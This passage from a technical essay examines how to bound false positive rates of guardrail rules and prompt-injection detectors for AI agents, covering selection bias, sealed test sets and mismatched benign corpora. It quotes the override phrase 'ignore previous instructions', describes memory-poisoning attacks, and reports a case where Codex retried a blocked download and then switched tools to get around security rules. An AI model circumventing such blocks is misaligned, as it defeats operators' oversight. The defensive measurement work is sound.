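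The shares don't have to be equal either. The company might reasonably allow two wrongful blocks a day for a broad rule that catches many attacks, and almost none for a rule that duplicates others. It might also allocate only 24 of the 30 blocks and keep the remaining six for future rules.

### Adding 50 rules to a certified collection

A certificate for 400 rules still holds after a rule is removed, but it doesn't cover new rules. Adding 50 rules that each have a false positive rate of 0.1% could raise the collection's rate by as much as five percentage points.

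The simplest solution is to run all 450 rules on 500 new samples. If none fires, the limit is again 0.597%. The team could also run only the 50 new rules on the new samples and combine the result with the original clean test. Adding the two limits would give 1.2%, and confidence would drop to 90% because each limit has a 5% chance of error. A joint calculation gives a better result. The chance that both tests are clean is at most e^(−500 · S), where S is now the sum of the old collection's rate and the new rules' rate, so the limit for all 450 rules is 0.599% with 95% confidence. If one event in either test had set off a rule, pooling the tests would give a limit of about 0.95%.

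Since the smaller test sets the limit, adding a thinly tested batch of rules can raise the limit for the whole collection. Suppose the company has certified its 400 rules at 0.01% with about 30,000 clean events, and then tests the 50 new ones on only 500. The limit for the enlarged collection goes back to 0.6%, sixty times the target, even though eight-ninths of the rules were tested on about 30,000 events. Until it has tested the new rules on that many events as well, the company can run them in log-only mode, so that the certificate for the 400 blocking rules still holds.

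## When the same samples are used to write and to test the rules

The 0.6% limit on the false positive rate of a collection that never fired on 500 benign samples holds only if the team did not discard any rule for firing on them. Most gates run every candidate rule on those samples and drop the ones that fire, so the remaining collection has zero false positives on them, whatever its rate on other events. That zero results from how the team chose its rules, so it does not support the 0.6% limit.

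### How misfiring rules pass the gate

A candidate rule with a false positive rate of q passes a gate of n samples with probability (1 − q)^n. If it passes, it adds at most q to the collection's rate. On average, each candidate therefore adds at most

q · (1 − q)^n

This is small for very good rules because q is small, and for bad rules because they hardly ever pass. It peaks at q = 1/(n + 1), which is almost exactly 1/n. With 500 samples, the peak is at 0.2%. A rule with that rate fires once in 500 samples on average, but has a 37% chance of not firing on any of them.

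Suppose the company's authors wrote 1,090 candidates, all with a rate of 0.2% and all firing independently. About 400 of them pass. Together those 400 flag

1 − (1 − 0.002)^400 = 55%

of new harmless events. The table repeats the calculation for 1,090 candidates with other rates.

| True rate of each candidate | Chance of passing | Rules that pass | New harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
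| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1,085 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1,037 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 661 | 48% |
| 0.2% | 37% | 401 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 89 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 7 | 7% |
| 5% | almost none | 0 | 0% |

Even in the worst row, the gate reduces the share of harmless events flagged from 89%, with all 1,090 candidates, to 55%. But the clean result gives no information about that remaining 55%, because a clean result is certain once the gate has filtered the rules on the same samples. If somebody had chosen the same 400 rules before the test, the chance that none would fire on 500 samples would have been 0.45^500, or less than 1 in 10^170.

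Real collections usually do better than this, because few rules have rates near 0.2%. Many patterns are so specific that they almost never match harmless text, while others fire on several percent of it. A rule with a 5% rate has less than one chance in 100 billion of passing. Rules also often fire on the same events, which lowers the collection's rate further.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 13,998 malware detection rules from reports of what malicious programs did in a test environment. They kept the 8,648 rules that met their requirements, one of which was that a rule fire on none of 7,006 benign files. This requirement removed some plainly bad rules, including one that flagged any program that changed the computer's proxy settings, which 158 of the benign files did.

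If nobody had used those 7,006 files to select rules, the upper bound on the collection's false positive rate would have been 0.04%. The rules flagged an average of 1.6% of benign files from the following twelve months, and 3.5% in the worst month. Changes in the software over that year, rather than selection, may explain some of the increase.

The result is still far below the worst case. Whatever the candidates' false positive rates, the rates of the rules that remain from M candidates add up to at most M/(2.72 · n) on average, which is 74% here. Many of the 8,648 rules were near-duplicates, and Saul and colleagues sorted the full set into about 2,400 groups.

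### Thresholds tuned until nothing fires

Even if none of its rules is bad, a team can reach the worst case by setting each classifier's threshold as low as possible without causing a false alarm on the benign corpus.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) studies alarms that are meant to warn when further training is damaging a language model. Each alarm follows one statistic, called a channel, and fires when that statistic drifts too far. In a simulation with 12 independent channels, Wang set the thresholds so that no channel raised a false alarm on the calibration data. On new data, individual channels raised false alarms in 4% to 58% of cases, and at least one channel did so in 98.5%.

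These figures are so high because the calibration data contained only two series. If a channel's threshold is just above the higher of two peaks, a third series exceeds it whenever its peak is the highest of the three, which happens one time in three. The chance that at least one of 12 channels fires is then 1 − (2/3)^12, or 99.2%, close to what Wang found.

The same reasoning applies to larger calibration sets. If the threshold is just above the highest of 500 benign scores, a new harmless event exceeds it with probability 1/501. If 400 independent detectors are tuned this way, the probability that at least one flags a new harmless event is again 55%.

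Wang also used real training runs, calibrating on two healthy runs and testing on a third. In all three rotations, the combined monitor raised a false alarm on the held-out run. Wang calls reporting zero false alarms on the calibration runs "a definition, not a result".

Reusing samples is less of a problem when only one detector is tuned. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) set a watermark detector's threshold on 200 unmarked responses, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and measured the actual rate on 800 others. Over 20 random splits, the rate averaged 4.8% and ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, about as much spread as sampling alone would produce. The average is close to the target because they tuned only one detector and didn't aim for zero.

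### An estimate from the gate's own log

A team that has already filtered its rules can still learn something from the test if it recorded which candidates fired on which samples. It can leave out one sample at a time, find the rules that would have passed on the remaining samples, and check whether those rules fire on the one left out.

Here is part of such a log.

| Candidate | Fired on samples |
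|---|---|
| A | 17 |
| B | 17 and 203 |
| C | 88 |
| D | 88 |
| E | 310 and 411 |
| F | none |

The gate keeps only F. Without sample 17, rule A would also have passed and would have raised a false positive on that sample. Without sample 203, nothing changes, because B still fires on sample 17. Sample 88 counts once, although both C and D would have passed without it. Samples 310 and 411 don't count, because either one alone is enough to remove E.

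A sample therefore counts if it was the only one to set off some candidate rule. The share of such samples estimates the collection's false positive rate on new events. If 30 of the company's 500 samples count, the estimate is 30/500 = 6%, or 18,000 wrongful blocks a day. Applying the usual bound to this collection would wrongly give a maximum of 1,790 a day.

The method would have detected the worst case above. With 1,090 candidate rules that each have a false positive rate of 0.2%, about 276 of the 500 samples would each be the only sample to trigger some rule, so the method would estimate a combined false positive rate of 55%. On average, the method estimates the rate of a collection filtered on 499 samples rather than 500, so it is very slightly pessimistic.

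It requires that the log include the rejected candidates, that the gate run each candidate on every sample instead of stopping at the first firing, and that the rule writers have written the candidates without looking at the corpus.

The calculation is related to the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught n animals and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by n. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out one animal at a time gives the same formula, because an animal is new to the rest of the catch exactly when it is the only one of its species. For the gate, a false positive after filtering must come from a kind of event missing from the corpus. Almost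 every text in a corpus may be unique, so the gate's version of the estimate counts a sample only if some rule would have fired on it.

Feldman and colleagues also give a limit on the error. The mean squared error of a leave-one-out estimate is at most

1/(2n) + 3γ

where γ is the average share of events that the collection treats differently after the removal of one sample. In the worst case above, γ is about 0.07%, so the typical error is at most about 6 percentage points. That is good enough to distinguish 55% from 0.6%, but not to certify a rate of 0.1%.

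Small estimates are less reliable in relative terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the population, no method can estimate the unseen share to within a given percentage of its true value. If only one sample in 500 counts, the estimate is 0.2%, but the true rate could easily be several times higher.

### A bound from the same log

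The team can also compute an upper bound. With the samples in random order, the team marks the first one that set off each rejected rule. In the log above, these are samples 17, 88 and 310. The gate would have rejected the same rules if it had seen only the marked samples, so the unmarked samples resemble a test that the remaining rules passed. The bound has to account for the team having chosen the marked samples based on the results.

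Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, derive such a bound for any procedure whose outcome a smaller set of samples can reproduce. If the team marked k of 500 samples, the 95% bound is the value of p that solves

(0.05 / 500) · Σ [C(m, k) / C(500, k)] · (1 − p)^−(500 − m) = 1, summed over m = k, …, 499

The number of marked samples is at least the number that count in the leave-one-out estimate. The table assumes the two numbers are equal, which is the most favorable case.

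| Marked samples in 500 | Leave-one-out estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 6% | 9.6% |

With no marked samples, the gate rejected nothing, and the ordinary bound of 0.6% would have applied to the whole list of candidates. Campi and Garatti's method gives a higher bound, 0.9%, because it has to work for every possible k.

In the scenario approach, engineers design a system to satisfy a set of randomly sampled conditions, then use similar bounds to limit how often a new condition will break it. The bound depends on the number of "support constraints", the conditions whose removal would change the design. For the gate, a support constraint is a sample that was the only one to trigger some rule. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014) works out the general link between the two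 theories.

### Editing a rule instead of dropping it

Rule authors often repair a candidate rule that fires on a benign sample instead of dropping it, which removes the protection that dropping provides. A rule with a false positive rate of 1% fires on about five of 500 benign samples, so a gate that drops any rule that fires would almost certainly remove it. If the author instead adds exceptions that quote those five texts, the rule passes but still fires on nearly 1% of new events, because few of them repeat those texts. A set of 400 independent rules like this would flag 98% of harmless events.

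A better edit fixes the cause of the false positive. If the rule fires on "ignore previous instructions" in office mail, the author might also require a nearby mention of the system prompt, which would prevent false positives on messages outside the corpus too. Both edits give zero firings on the 500 samples, so the author can tell which kind they made only by testing the rule on new samples.

The leave-one-out estimate is also harder to calculate, because nobody knows how the author would have edited the rule without a given sample. A sample still counts if it was the only one to trigger a rule's first version. A sample that triggered the rule together with others may also count, if the edit prompted by the others would not have covered it, so the count from the log is a minimum.

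Campi and Garatti's bound doesn't carry over in general, because it assumes that removing unmarked samples leaves the choice of marked ones unchanged. An older argument, from Littlestone and Warmuth's work on compression in 1986, still applies if the editor is a program that always makes the same edits and sees only the samples on which a rule fired. If it saw k samples and the final rules fire on none of the 500, the bound is the p at which

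C(500, k) · (1 − p)^(500 − k) = 0.05 / 500

The first factor allows for every possible choice of the k samples, and the division by 500 allows for every value of k. For k = 30 the bound is about 23%, compared with 9.6% for dropping.

### Keeping a test set sealed

The simplest remedy is a fresh test set that nobody uses to write, edit or select the rules. Rule authors can use the old corpus as often as they like. When the rules are final, someone runs them once on the fresh set, and the ordinary bound and sample sizes apply again.

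Most of the cost of new test samples is in labelling them. Splitting the existing 500 samples in half would avoid that cost, but even a test with no false positives on 250 samples can only bound the false positive rate at 1.2%, and the gate would let more bad rules through. The test samples must also be out of reach of any person or language model that writes rules, including a model that can search the company's files.

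Once the team has studied the failures in a sealed set, that set is no longer fresh. It can join the gate's corpus, where it helps to remove bad rules, while a new set takes its place. This rotation suits a team that releases rules regularly, but each release needs new samples. Monthly releases with a 0.1% limit on the false positive rate would take about 36,000 labelled samples a year.

### Asking a sealed set more than once

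A team can use the same sealed set for several attempts if it learns very little from each one. Suppose a colleague keeps the set and answers only "pass" or "fail" for the whole collection, and the team stops at the first pass. After a failure, the team's next version can depend on the fact that the last one failed, but not on the samples themselves. The versions it will try are therefore effectively fixed in advance, so the team only needs to divide the 5% error allowance among them. Five attempts at a 1% limit need 459 samples in total, whereas a team that studies each failure needs 459 new ones per attempt.

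Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a general version. If the answers so far could have taken any of H forms, the next analysis could have taken at most H forms too, and its chance of error grows by at most a factor of H. More informative answers allow more forms and so require more samples, as these cases for a 1% limit and three attempts show:

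- If the colleague says only "pass" or "fail", the team needs 408 samples.
- If the colleague also names one of the 400 rules that fired, it needs 1,491.

The extra samples may well be worth it, because a team that hears only "fail" has no idea which rule to repair.

Submitting rules one at a time weakens the guarantee more. Suppose 400 rules go through the sealed set individually, and the team has agreed to stop if more than five fail. There are about 84 billion possible patterns of answers, which raises the upper limit on the false positive rate from 0.6% to about 5.5% for the rules that passed on 500 samples. SparseValidate, a procedure by Dwork and colleagues, uses this principle and works best when few submissions fail. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also describes a method that gives only yes-or-no answers.

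Dwork and colleagues' best-known method, the reusable holdout or Thresholdout, can also return a rate. It works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how often a rule fires on harmless events.
2. The program calculates the answer on an open training set and on the sealed holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer.
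4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single sample from influencing the answers much, so the analyst can't fit rules to individual samples. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal a large difference between the two sets.

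The method is a poor fit for guardrail rules. With a threshold of one percentage point, it would normally report the training rate of zero for each of the 400 rules with a true rate of 0.2%. The team would have to query the whole collection to discover its combined rate of 55%. The guarantee also requires about 7 million samples under the theorem by Dwork and colleagues, for 1,000 questions, an accuracy of five percentage points, a 5% chance of error and a budget of one. An accuracy of 0.01 points would require more than a trillion. The method may work with far fewer samples in practice, but a certificate depends on the guarantee. A few pass-or-fail attempts on a sealed set are a better choice.

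### Language models that write rules against a fixed gate

Automatic rule writing makes selection bias worse because it can produce many more candidates while the benign corpus stays the same size. A person might give up on a rule after two or three failures, but a program can submit thousands of variants, and some will pass by chance. If it produced 61,000 independent candidates, each with a false positive rate of 1%, about 400 would pass a test that requires flagging none of 500 benign samples. Together, those 400 rules would flag 98% of new harmless events.

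Some systems also give the model the samples on which its rules fired. *RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a program that writes rules for Suricata, a network traffic monitor. The program runs each rule on recordings of harmless traffic. If a rule fires, a language model receives both the harmless and the malicious connections that the rule matched, and gets up to three attempts to repair the rule. Repairing a rule this way can hide a false positive without fixing its cause.

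Ur Rehman and colleagues therefore measured false positives on harmless recordings that the gate had not used. The gate and repairs reduced the false positive rate on these recordings from 0.128% to 0.006%, which suggests that what the model learned from the gate's recordings largely carried over to other recordings from the same collection.

However, the separation was incomplete. The program also removes familiar harmless traffic before the model writes any rules, using a list drawn from the whole collection, including the test recordings. The 0.006% is also an average over 1,296 separate sets of rules, one for each malware recording. A company that ran all the sets together could see alarms on up to about 8% of harmless recordings if each set fired on different ones.

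Instructions to the model that writes the rules can reduce false positives but don't measure them. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes an agent defense that adds new patterns after each batch of failures and keeps all the old ones. Its prompt tells the model to check whether a pattern would match a harmless task and to narrow it if so. The result depends on which harmless tasks the model thinks of, just as a human author's negative examples depend on what the author thinks of. *AIR* (2026) had GPT-5 write safety rules for agents and found that some fitted particular examples too closely and generalized poorly.

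Even the gate's log stops being useful when there are enough candidates. Feldman and colleagues prove that if a procedure picks the best-looking of 2^n + 1 candidates, no method can reliably estimate that candidate's true rate from the same n samples. A program that generates variants of a pattern could produce the roughly one million candidates this takes for 20 samples, but not the 2^500 + 1 it takes for 500.

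Holding the worst case to an average of 1% by enlarging the gate would take about 40,000 samples for 1,090 candidates, and about 515,000 for the 13,998 candidates in *Trident*. With a sealed set, 299 clean samples are enough to prove the same limit however many candidates the program tried, although a collection with a true rate close to 1% will probably fail the test.

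## Whether the benign samples resemble agent traffic

A sealed test set prevents the team from fitting its rules to the samples, but the bound still applies only to the population the samples came from. If the company drew its 500 harmless samples from public chat prompts, its 0.6% bound is for public chat prompts. It applies to the agents' traffic only if the samples are effectively a random draw from that traffic.

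### Low rates on prose, high rates on tool outputs

Liu measured how much the source of the samples matters. The 339 harmless tool outputs mentioned earlier came from the AgentDojo benchmark. Liu replayed a second benchmark, τ-bench, in the same way. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and its 675 tasks produced another 1,533 harmless outputs. For comparison, Liu collected 7,504 passages of ordinary text from README files, business emails and educational web pages.

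Here are seven of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
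| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, so a team that tested it on those would have expected few problems. But it would have stopped most of the agents' tasks. Qualifire Sentinel had a high false positive rate on prose and almost no false positives on tool outputs. A team that compared the two on web pages and emails could easily have picked the wrong one.

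Liu found that detectors rank fairly similarly by false positive rate on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (a rank correlation of 0.67), and calls false positive behavior a stable property of a detector. The ranking is useful for choosing a detector, but certification requires the rate itself, which was much less stable. Prismor's rate was seven times higher on τ-bench than on AgentDojo, while Prompt Guard 1's was nearly seven times lower.

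Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, which gives an upper bound of 0.88% if the outputs are independent. It flagged 0.7% of the τ-bench outputs, which is within that bound, but reading the AgentDojo result as "no false positives" would have been wrong. Four detectors flagged none of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs, for a bound of 0.2%, but three of them exceeded it on AgentDojo, flagging two or three of the 339 outputs (0.6% to 0.9%). These counts are small, but at a rate of 0.2% the expected count is less than one.

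Formatting explains part of the difference. When Liu stripped the markup from README files, PIGuard's false positive rate on them fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing the field names from a larger set of AgentDojo records cut PIGuard's rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text, and changing this label from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. The benign corpus should therefore store the exact text that reaches the rules, including brackets, field names and escaped line breaks, rather than a cleaned-up copy, which would represent a different population.

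Both benchmarks are simulations, and Liu expects rates in real use to differ because real web pages and documents are messier.

### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

Some rules check an agent's actions rather than the text it reads, and they depend on the benign samples just as much. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied an attack that plants a false instruction in an agent's long-term memory, such as one to email copies of reports to an outside address. In a later session, the agent has to read the address from memory before it can send the email. Leong trained a classifier on the order of tool calls, and it mostly learned to flag any session where the agent reads its memory and then sends an email.

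The classifier's false positive rate was 10.3% in the first evaluation. In every "negative" session there, the attacker had already planted the instruction and the agent had not carried it out, so none of the sessions was ordinary work. Leong then ran 4,160 ordinary sessions on 13 models, in which agents looked up things like deadlines and emailed a status report to their team. The classifier flagged 41.2% of them.

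Even 41.2% is an average over the experiment's own mix of sessions and models. The classifier never fired on the quarter of sessions that began with nothing stored in memory, and it fired on 54.9% of the rest. It also never fired on GPT-4o and three other models, which sent their emails without consulting memory, but its false positive rate was between 76% and 100% on three models that checked memory first. A team that tested only on GPT-4o would have seen zero false positives in 320 sessions and reported an upper bound of 0.9%. The rate also depended on the software around the model. The classifier never fired on GPT-4.1-mini with one memory tool, but it flagged all 60 of that model's harmless sessions in a different agent framework.

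One repair is to flag a session only if the email goes outside the organization. This flagged no harmless sessions in the corpus, because all of them sent their email to a colleague. Leong then set 200 legitimate tasks that required writing to a client, vendor or auditor, and the agents sent 129 of these emails. Checking the recipient alone necessarily flagged all 129, and requiring both checks to fire flagged 58, or 45%.

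A larger corpus doesn't solve the problem if it covers only one kind of agent. The 208,127 harmless sessions behind CloneGuard's published rates come from three public datasets of agents fixing GitHub issues. The rule that looks for a sensitive file being read before data leaves the machine fired five times, always on a legitimate test script that read a configuration file and then made a web request. If the sessions are independent, the upper bound on the rule's false positive rate is 0.005% of sessions, which is excellent for agents that fix GitHub issues. CloneGuard's developers state that the data includes no browser agents, financial workflows, groups of autonomous agents or use of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. They treat their sequence rules as experimental in those settings. An agent that sends out invoices normally reads confidential records and transmits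 them, so its false positive rate could be closer to Leong's than to 0.005%.

Rules written before agents existed have the same problem. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from June 2026 on AI coding agents that set off the company's rules for Windows computers. In one case, Claude Code was automating a web browser through an add-on that decrypted stored browser credentials. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. After a rule blocked it, Codex tried several variations and then switched to a second such tool, which another rule blocked.

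Sophos doesn't give the number of harmless events, so no one can calculate a false positive rate from these data. It also argues that some of the rules fired correctly, because decrypting credentials is risky no matter who does it. But under the company's written claim, blocking a legitimate task is a false positive. The Codex case also suggests that any corpus recorded while the rules were not blocking lacks the retries an agent makes after a block. Once blocking is on, one false positive can lead the agent to take more unusual steps that trigger further false positives.

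### How much a mismatch costs

Suppose a share m of the agents' harmless traffic has no counterpart in the benign corpus. The test provides no evidence about this part, so the rules might fire on all of it. If U is the upper bound for the rest, the limit for the whole traffic is

(1 − m) · U + m

With m = 5% and U = 0.6%, the limit is about 5.6%, or 16,700 wrongful blocks a day for the company. Collecting more samples of the same kinds lowers U but not m, so even a million clean samples would leave the limit at 5%. To certify 0.01%, the company would need a corpus that covers all but fewer than 30 of the company's 300,000 daily events.

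A reviewer can estimate m, the share of live events with no counterpart in the corpus, by drawing live events at random and checking whether each has one. If all 299 events in a sample do, m is below 1% with 95% confidence. However, deciding what counts as a counterpart takes judgment. A team that can draw live events at random would usually do better to label them and add them to the test set.

More often, the corpus contains every kind of event but in the wrong proportions. Suppose no kind of event is more than r times as common in the traffic as in the corpus. The false positive rate in the traffic is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share multiplied by the rate at which the rules fire on it. Each share is at most r times the corresponding share in the corpus, so the sum is at most r times the corpus rate:

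rate in traffic ≤ r · rate in corpus

If r = 3, the 0.6% limit becomes 1.8%, and bringing it back to 0.6% by sampling alone takes three times as many samples. If some traffic has no counterpart among the benign samples, r is infinite.

When the team knows what proportion of traffic each kind of event makes up, it can do better by treating each kind as a separate group, or stratum. Suppose the company's traffic is 70% file contents, 20% emails and 10% web pages, but files were easiest to collect. No rule fired on any of the 500 samples.

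| Kind of event | Share of traffic | Samples | Limit for this kind alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | 70% | 450 | 0.66% |
| Emails | 20% | 40 | 7.2% |
| Web pages | 10% | 10 | 25.9% |

Across all traffic, the worst case is a rule collection that fires only on web pages, because the test included few of them. The rules could fire on 25.9% of web pages and still have a 5% chance of passing. Web pages make up a tenth of the traffic, so the limit is 2.6% rather than 0.6%, or about 7,800 wrongful blocks a day instead of 1,790. The general formula gives a slightly higher limit, 3.0%, since web pages are five times as common in the traffic as in the corpus. Dividing the error allowance among the three kinds and adding up their separate limits would give 5.9%.

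A few more samples of the right kinds can fix this. If the team adds 60 emails and 40 web pages and no rule fires on them, the limit falls to 0.59%. Adding 100 files instead would leave it at 2.6%. If the team can't get more samples, or if some rules have fired, it can randomly discard samples until the proportions are right. It has to choose which ones to discard without looking at where the rules fired. This leaves 70 files, 20 emails and 10 web pages, and the ordinary exact bound applies to them. If no rule fires on those 100 samples, the limit is 3.0%.

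False positive rates can differ widely between kinds of text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies on 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. The classifier flagged 25.2% of the legal texts, 1.2% of the financial texts, 0.4% of the code and none of the medical texts.

It isn't always obvious which groups of samples will trigger the most findings. lintai scans files that configure AI agents, such as skills and tool settings. Its *External Validation Field Update* (2026) lists 33 findings in 837 files from offensive-security projects, where one might expect the highest rate, but 20 in only 60 files from marketing and general projects. There were none in 140 files from official repositories. Many of the findings were correct, so these are flag rates rather than false positive rates. Still, a corpus of only official repositories would not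 have shown how the scanner behaves on other files.

Stratifying corrects only for the groupings the team has thought of. Within each group, the samples still have to be drawn at random from that kind of traffic. For example, ten pages from one documentation site don't represent the web, even if the web group has the right weight.

### What each source of samples can support

Most teams build a benign corpus from whatever samples they can get. For each source, the table lists the population to which a clean test applies.

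| Source | Where the limit applies | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompts | Requests that people type into chat assistants | Tool calls and tool outputs |
| Skill files | Skills in the registry sampled | Text that appears while an agent works |
| Replayed benchmarks | Outputs of the simulated tools | Long, messy documents and real web pages |
| Recorded sessions | The same kind of agent doing the same kind of task | Other agents, tools and users |
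| Synthetic text | Whatever the generator produces | Cases its author did not think of |
| Hard negatives | Harmless text selected in the same way | Ordinary events and their proportions |

Recorded sessions from the company's own agents come closest to what the claim requires, provided someone samples them at random and checks that they are harmless. Replayed benchmarks are a good second choice for a team with no traffic yet, because nobody has to label the outputs. Public prompts are plentiful, but Liu's results show that text from outside an agent may reveal little about tool outputs.

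Hard negatives are harmless samples chosen because they resemble attacks. NotInject, from PIGuard's developers, consists of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. XSTest similarly checks whether chatbots refuse too much, using safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

Shire and Kim compiled 1,472 hard negatives. They selected 872 by topic from public collections of prompts and conversations, and wrote the other 600 themselves. Among the detectors they tested was a small set of keyword and regular-expression patterns, much like a guardrail rule collection. On the ordinary test set it had a precision of 1.0, which means that it fired on none of the 1,848 harmless prompts. That result would give an upper bound of 0.16%. On the hard negatives it fired 337 times, or 22.9%. (It also caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary set, so its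 clean record there came partly from hardly ever firing.)

Each figure is correct for its own population, and the rate in use depends on the mixture. If 1% of the company's events resembled these hard negatives, the patterns would wrongly block about 690 of them a day. The patterns could meet the 0.01% target only if such events made up no more than about one in 2,300. A garden furniture retailer might meet that condition, but a security firm whose agents read incident reports all day would not. Shire and Kim point out that one cannot predict the rate in use from the rate on hard negatives without knowing how common such text is in the application.

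A false positive limit established on hard negatives may not hold for easy samples. ProtectAI v2 flagged 21.6% of Shire and Kim's hard negatives but 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, which are plain customer-service records that look easy. The samples that look hard to a person may not be the ones a classifier gets wrong. Text patterns are more predictable because their authors can read what they match, but CloneGuard's build rule shows that even a fixed rule can misfire on an everyday routine.

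Tuning on handwritten hard negatives can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Shire and Kim retrained two classifiers with additional hard negatives similar to the ones they had written. The classifiers then raised almost no false positives on the 600 written samples, but still raised many on the 872 from public sources. Rule authors could get the same misleading improvement by editing their patterns until none fires on a handwritten set. Hard negatives are most useful in the gate, where they expose weak rules quickly, and as a separately reported stress test.

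A team with several sources can check how well its results carry over to a new one by holding out each source in turn, writing and editing the rules using the others, and counting firings on the held-out source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses this approach to set thresholds for a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. With the threshold set for a 3% false positive rate on benign datasets, the classifier caught 87.9% of attacks on agents. At 0.4%, it caught 24.3%, so keeping the false positive rate low on unfamiliar text can greatly reduce detection. For a rule collection, the worst held-out source gives a rough idea of what to expect from a new source, but not a bound, because six sources provide only six observations of how sources differ.

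### The baselines of older rule collections

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) has faced this problem for years. It contains patterns that web application firewalls use to block attacks on websites. Its basic tests resemble those for agent rules, since *Testing the Rule Set* asks authors for positive and negative cases for each rule. The project's testing tool can also run the rules on a large collection of news sentences and count the matches.

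Wallarm's *Testing ModSecurity for false positives by books texts* uses literature in the same way. A short script sends each line of several Project Gutenberg books to a server protected by the CRS and counts every blocked request as a false positive. This text is free, nearly unlimited and certainly harmless. It also tests for a known weakness, since OWASP's notes on the stricter CRS modes mention an SQL injection rule that often fired on natural language. But novels contain no session tokens, file uploads or structured data, so a clean run supports a limit on the false positive rate only for free text in form fields.

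Developers also test on real traffic when they can get it. The CRS project's *False negatives false positives* (2025) describes a project veteran testing a rule change on log files from the person who reported the problem. Such logs are realistic, but they come from one site, and the developers have them only because something went wrong there.

Sigma has a more systematic baseline. Its *goodlog tests* use a versioned collection of harmless Windows logs. Versioning is a good practice to copy because it lets anyone repeat a test on the same samples. A copy of the collection's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, explains how users can donate logs from their own machines and gives examples of how the maintainers generated more on test systems.

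Yet Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) warns that Sigma rules produce many false positives in practice and usually need tailoring to each environment. Its example is PsExec, a tool for running commands on other computers. Attackers use it to spread through a network, but administrators at some companies use it every day. A shared baseline can't show how often administrators at a particular company use it. The CRS and Sigma baselines are good at catching rules that misfire almost everywhere, but they aren't random samples of any one organization's traffic.

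### Wrong labels

These calculations assume that the benign samples are harmless. netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* suggests ways to collect clean traffic for tuning the CRS, including reviewing it by hand, accepting only known addresses, and using a test system cut off from the internet. Several of these make the labels more reliable by narrowing the population, and traffic from known colleagues differs from customer traffic. It also describes a workshop in which its author demonstrated how to exclude a false positive, using an alarm that turned out to be a real attack.

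A few attacks hidden among the benign samples barely change the bound. If three of the company's 500 samples were attacks and no rule fired on them, the test had 497 harmless samples, and the bound rises from 0.597% to 0.601%. The gate is affected more, because a good rule that fires on a hidden attack looks like a bad rule, and the team drops it or edits it until it misses that attack.

Shire and Kim checked 200 randomly chosen hard negatives. The first author judged three of them not clearly benign, and a second person, who saw neither those labels nor the detectors' results, agreed on all but one of the 200. Shire and Kim argue that any attacks left among the hard negatives could only make the measured false positive rate too high. That holds for a detector that catches most attacks, but their own pattern set fired on 22.9% of the hard negatives and only 3.5% of attacks, so any remaining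 attacks would probably have lowered its measured rate slightly.

Automatic labelling can fail on a larger scale. To test detection, Liu planted attacks in AgentDojo's data and at first labelled an output as an attack only if it contained the planted text word for word. AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it formats an output, so this method labelled all 144 outputs containing one particular attack template, out of three, as benign. Counting these alongside the 585 truly harmless outputs would have given a perfect detector an apparent false positive rate of 20%. Liu fixed this by running each tool call with and without the attack and labelling the output as an attack if the two results differed.

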